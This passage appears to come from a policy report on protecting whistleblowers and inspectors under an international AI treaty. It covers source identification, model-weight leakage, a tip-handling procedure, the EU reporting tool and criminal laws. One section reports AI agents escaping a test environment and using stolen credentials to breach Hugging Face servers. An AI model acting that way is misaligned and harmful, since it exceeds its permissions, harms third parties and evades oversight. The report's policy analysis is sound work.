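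Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend similar percentages for AI. They found that money was a motive in 27 per cent of their cases, although rewards were rarely available, and that moral reasons played a part in at least 87 per cent. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent. Most of the cases were American, and all came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the figures are weak evidence about people who reported quietly. The low share who sought anonymity, 13 per cent, probably reflects this choice of cases.

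A reward set as a percentage of a fine would be hard to use in a treaty, because there may be no fine to share. Under the November 2025 draft, violators might face extra monitoring or lose their chips, neither of which would raise money to pay a source. Someone would have to finance a reward fund in advance. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their text and warned that other governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

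Rewards could still make sources more willing to report. If getting caught would be 50 times as bad for a source as a successful report would be good, the source should accept at most a 2 per cent chance that the channel is a trap. If a reward triples the value of success, that limit rises to almost 6 per cent.

Requiring confirmation before payment would discourage people who invent stories for money, but not an intelligence service, whose officers get their salaries either way. It also wouldn't stop a state from sending a true report to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. A state could even use payment to test what inspectors know. If its officer reports a hidden data centre and is paid, the state knows that inspectors have evidence from another source. To avoid this, the inspectorate could pay only after publishing its findings. It could also hold the money abroad until the source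 leaves the country, since an engineer who suddenly becomes rich is easy to notice.

### Eight people who know about a training run

Baker and colleagues base much of their confidence in insiders on how many people work on large models. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. It would be difficult to keep that many people quiet. But a state hiding a training run would involve far fewer people, which would also make a source easier to identify.

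Suppose a team of eight carries out an undeclared training run on chips that the laboratory has declared as answering customers' questions. One member reports to inspectors that the team switched to a new training method, which only five of the eight knew, and that the run crashed and restarted on the night of 9 May, which only three knew. Two people knew both facts. If inspectors ask only whether anyone has used the chips for training, the state has eight equally likely suspects. If they mention both facts, the probability that each of those two people is the source rises from 12.5 to 50 per cent.

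The number of suspects can decide whether reporting is worthwhile. Suppose random inspections have kept the state's belief that any given inspection followed a tip at 9 per cent, and the state punishes one suspect with that probability. With eight suspects, reporting adds about 0.9 percentage points to the source's risk. If punishment is 50 times as bad as success is good, the added expected harm is less than half the benefit. With two suspects, it is almost twice the benefit, even before allowing for how much the inspectors' questions would strengthen the state's belief in a tip.

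The state can also try to catch a source by giving each member of a team a slightly different version of the same plan, with one of two chip counts, one of two start dates and one of two project names. These details make eight combinations, enough for a team of eight. An inspector who repeats one detail narrows the suspects to four, and one who repeats all three identifies the source. Ten such details would distinguish everyone in a laboratory of a thousand people. Inspectors should therefore round numbers, avoid internal names and quote a document only if they know that many people received identical copies. The hash that Baker and colleagues propose also makes it harder for a laboratory to show each visitor a different declaration.

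The safest sources may be people outside the research staff. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and finance clerks among those who would know about an undeclared data centre. Hundreds of people might see an electricity bill or a delivery of cooling equipment. Their reports would reveal less about the training run than a researcher's would, but inspectors could act on them with much less risk to anyone.

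Specialists are much more exposed. A state would probably need hardware security experts to cheat on the chips themselves. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware, all of whom know each other. Inspectors might manage to speak to most of them, but their peers could also work out who had talked.

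As AI takes over more research work, even fewer people are likely to know about a run. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems that do engineering work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would know about it. An AI system also has no family to threaten, but its operator controls what it sees and could use it to send thousands of probing tips.

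Many sources will also have made themselves easy to identify before they contact an inspectorate. In half of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower first reported the problem inside the organisation. A team member who has already complained to a manager about the run will be the obvious suspect, however carefully the inspectors phrase their questions.

### What inspectors could take from a laboratory

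An AI laboratory's most valuable product is a file. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An inspector who smuggled out that card would have the finished model, whereas an inspector who memorized the shape of a part at a weapons plant would still need a factory to make it.

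The methods behind a model can be even easier to take. Scher notes that they are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. An experienced researcher might understand a new training method after a few minutes with the code and could not forget it. Managed access works when inspectors can cover whatever is unrelated to the treaty, but somebody or something has to examine a training method to decide whether it breaks the rules.

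Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Inspectors could run their tests on computers that both sides have secured and take away only an agreed amount of information, perhaps a single yes or no. An AI system could examine the code and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. Many of these tools still need development. In the November 2025 draft, inspectors would begin with physical access to the chips because existing remote monitoring is probably too easy to defeat. An intelligence service that wanted a rival's model weights would therefore have a strong reason to provoke an inspection in the early years of a treaty.

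A state might not need to get anyone inside a laboratory to spy on it. Daley considers an agreement under which laboratories regularly report how they use their chips. Over time, these reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and publications. They could also store the reports and reanalyze them years later with better AI systems.

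Planted tips would add to this problem, because each one gives inspectors a reason to request more data. A state could report a suspicious training run at a rival's data centre, leading inspectors to ask for six months of detailed records. If the state could see those records, it would get much of what it wanted without an inspection. The unfiltered sharing clause in the November 2025 draft would give the United States and China this opportunity.

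Daley argues that an agreement needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify that monitoring reveals compliance and as little else as possible. Laboratories and inspectors would measure what each method leaks, including under repeated requests. Researchers have done this for six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it would hold against a hostile government. Daley also expects a vicious circle in which states that fear spying share less data, other states still have doubts and demand more access, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Exposure of a single planted tip would probably make that worse.

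### Handling one tip without showing it to the accused

Suppose one of the team of eight uses a routine visit to tell an interviewer about the undeclared run. The interviewer should ask the source how many people know each fact, because the source can best answer this and the answer determines what everyone else may see.

The interviewer records the conversation and keeps the source's name in a separate file. A technical analyst receives only the claim that a particular group of chips is training a model instead of serving customers. The interviewer withholds the new method and the night of 9 May, although the analyst may ask whether the source knows about a specific point. A supervisor who can see both files but cannot order an inspection checks whether other reports could come from the same person.

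A planner then adds the chips to a list of perhaps 20 groups, most of them chosen at random by a computer, without knowing which group is the reason for the list. All 20 operators get the same request for the whole quarter's power records. Baker and colleagues think that such measurements could help distinguish training from everyday use. Customer demand would probably rise and fall with the working day, while a training run's power draw would stay steady for weeks and drop suddenly when the run crashes.

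If the records show a month of steady load, inspectors can ask the laboratory to explain it and can request a more detailed test of the chips. They should base every question on the records. The records will also show the crash on 9 May, so inspectors can eventually ask about it without relying on the source. The Council would receive only the records, the laboratory's explanation and the test results. WADA's lawyers proved their case against Russia in a similar way, from disks that the insider had never handled.

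A quarterly request for records might come too late, because a thousand chips could finish the run in 29 days. Daley points out that detecting a run after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Monthly requests would be faster but would reveal more about innocent laboratories. The laboratory might also falsify its records, so Baker and colleagues propose sensors in tamper-evident cases.

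The procedure also works only for declared chips, because a secret data centre has no power records to request. Inspectors could examine chip sales and electricity supplies across a region, and ask governments for satellite images of the region instead of one building. But a thousand chips need only about a megawatt, which a large factory could easily conceal. If these checks find nothing, the inspectorate must choose between visiting the site, which would expose the source, and leaving the tip on file while the violation may continue. It should ask the source about this choice during the first visit, because a later message could be dangerous.

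### The European Union's reporting tool

The European Union already has a channel for reports about AI companies. In November 2025 its AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Scher and colleagues cite Recital 172 of the Act, which extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Those protections have applied to reports under the Act since August 2026.

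The tool enforces a domestic regulation against companies, so it is only a partial model for a treaty. A company may want to know who reported it, but unlike a government, it cannot normally tap phones or arrest people. EU law also cannot protect an engineer in Shanghai, who could reach the website only through a network that the Chinese government monitors.

Under a treaty, officials could use the follow-up inbox to clear up a vague report without learning who sent it, an advantage over Portnoy's letters. But the sender would also learn something from each question about what the officials know. An inspectorate could limit this by asking only about what the sender had already written. Like any website, the tool is also easier to imitate than a guarded building.

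### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

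Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

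OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

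In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to a news site. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and said that current employees had become afraid to speak.

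The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and Korbak's account of a conversation without a written record is hard to check. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that requires sharing information.

OpenAI had invited METR and knew that Korbak was talking to it. If even an authorised contact can lose his job in a dispute over how he communicated, an unauthorised one will expect worse. The case also supports Baker and colleagues' proposal to agree in advance what employees may disclose. A written list would not have prevented every argument, but it would have let Korbak cite the relevant line and OpenAI cite the one it thought he had broken.

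### Laws that could make a report a crime

Whistleblowers can face criminal penalties far worse than losing a job. In China, Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside the country, in serious cases with life imprisonment. The recipient does not have to be a government, so an international inspectorate could qualify. Since July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has also covered other documents and data related to national security and interests, which could easily include the records of a large training run.

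Russian law explicitly mentions international organisations. Under Article 275 of the Criminal Code, giving one a state secret can be treason, which has carried a maximum penalty of life imprisonment since 2023. The 2022 law on "confidential cooperation", under which a court convicted Pavel Pishchulin, also covers cooperation with international organisations, even if the person passes on no secret.

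In the United States, the Espionage Act could apply if a report contained information about national defence. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years in prison for passing on trade secrets while knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, and giving them to an inspectorate run jointly with China might well count. A 2016 law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to report a crime, but only if they tell an American official or a lawyer. Scher and colleagues also describe American export rules that can require a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the country. An engineer could break those rules just by explaining a new chip to a foreign inspector.

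Both draft treaties would require states to prevent criminal cases against whistleblowers and would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting. But they protect only people who report credible information in good faith. A state could accept that rule and still prosecute a whistleblower for inventing a story, or for revealing a training method that the inspectors did not need to know. It could also hold the trial in secret, as Russia often does in treason cases.

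A treaty could partly address this by requiring each state to add an exemption to its criminal law before inspections begin. The exemption would have to name the inspectorate, list what people may tell it and cover honest mistakes. Inspectors could print it on the workplace posters that display their address. An engineer in a country with independent courts could then check beforehand whether walking into the inspectors' building and answering their questions is a crime, though the exemption would not stop a government that ignores its own laws.
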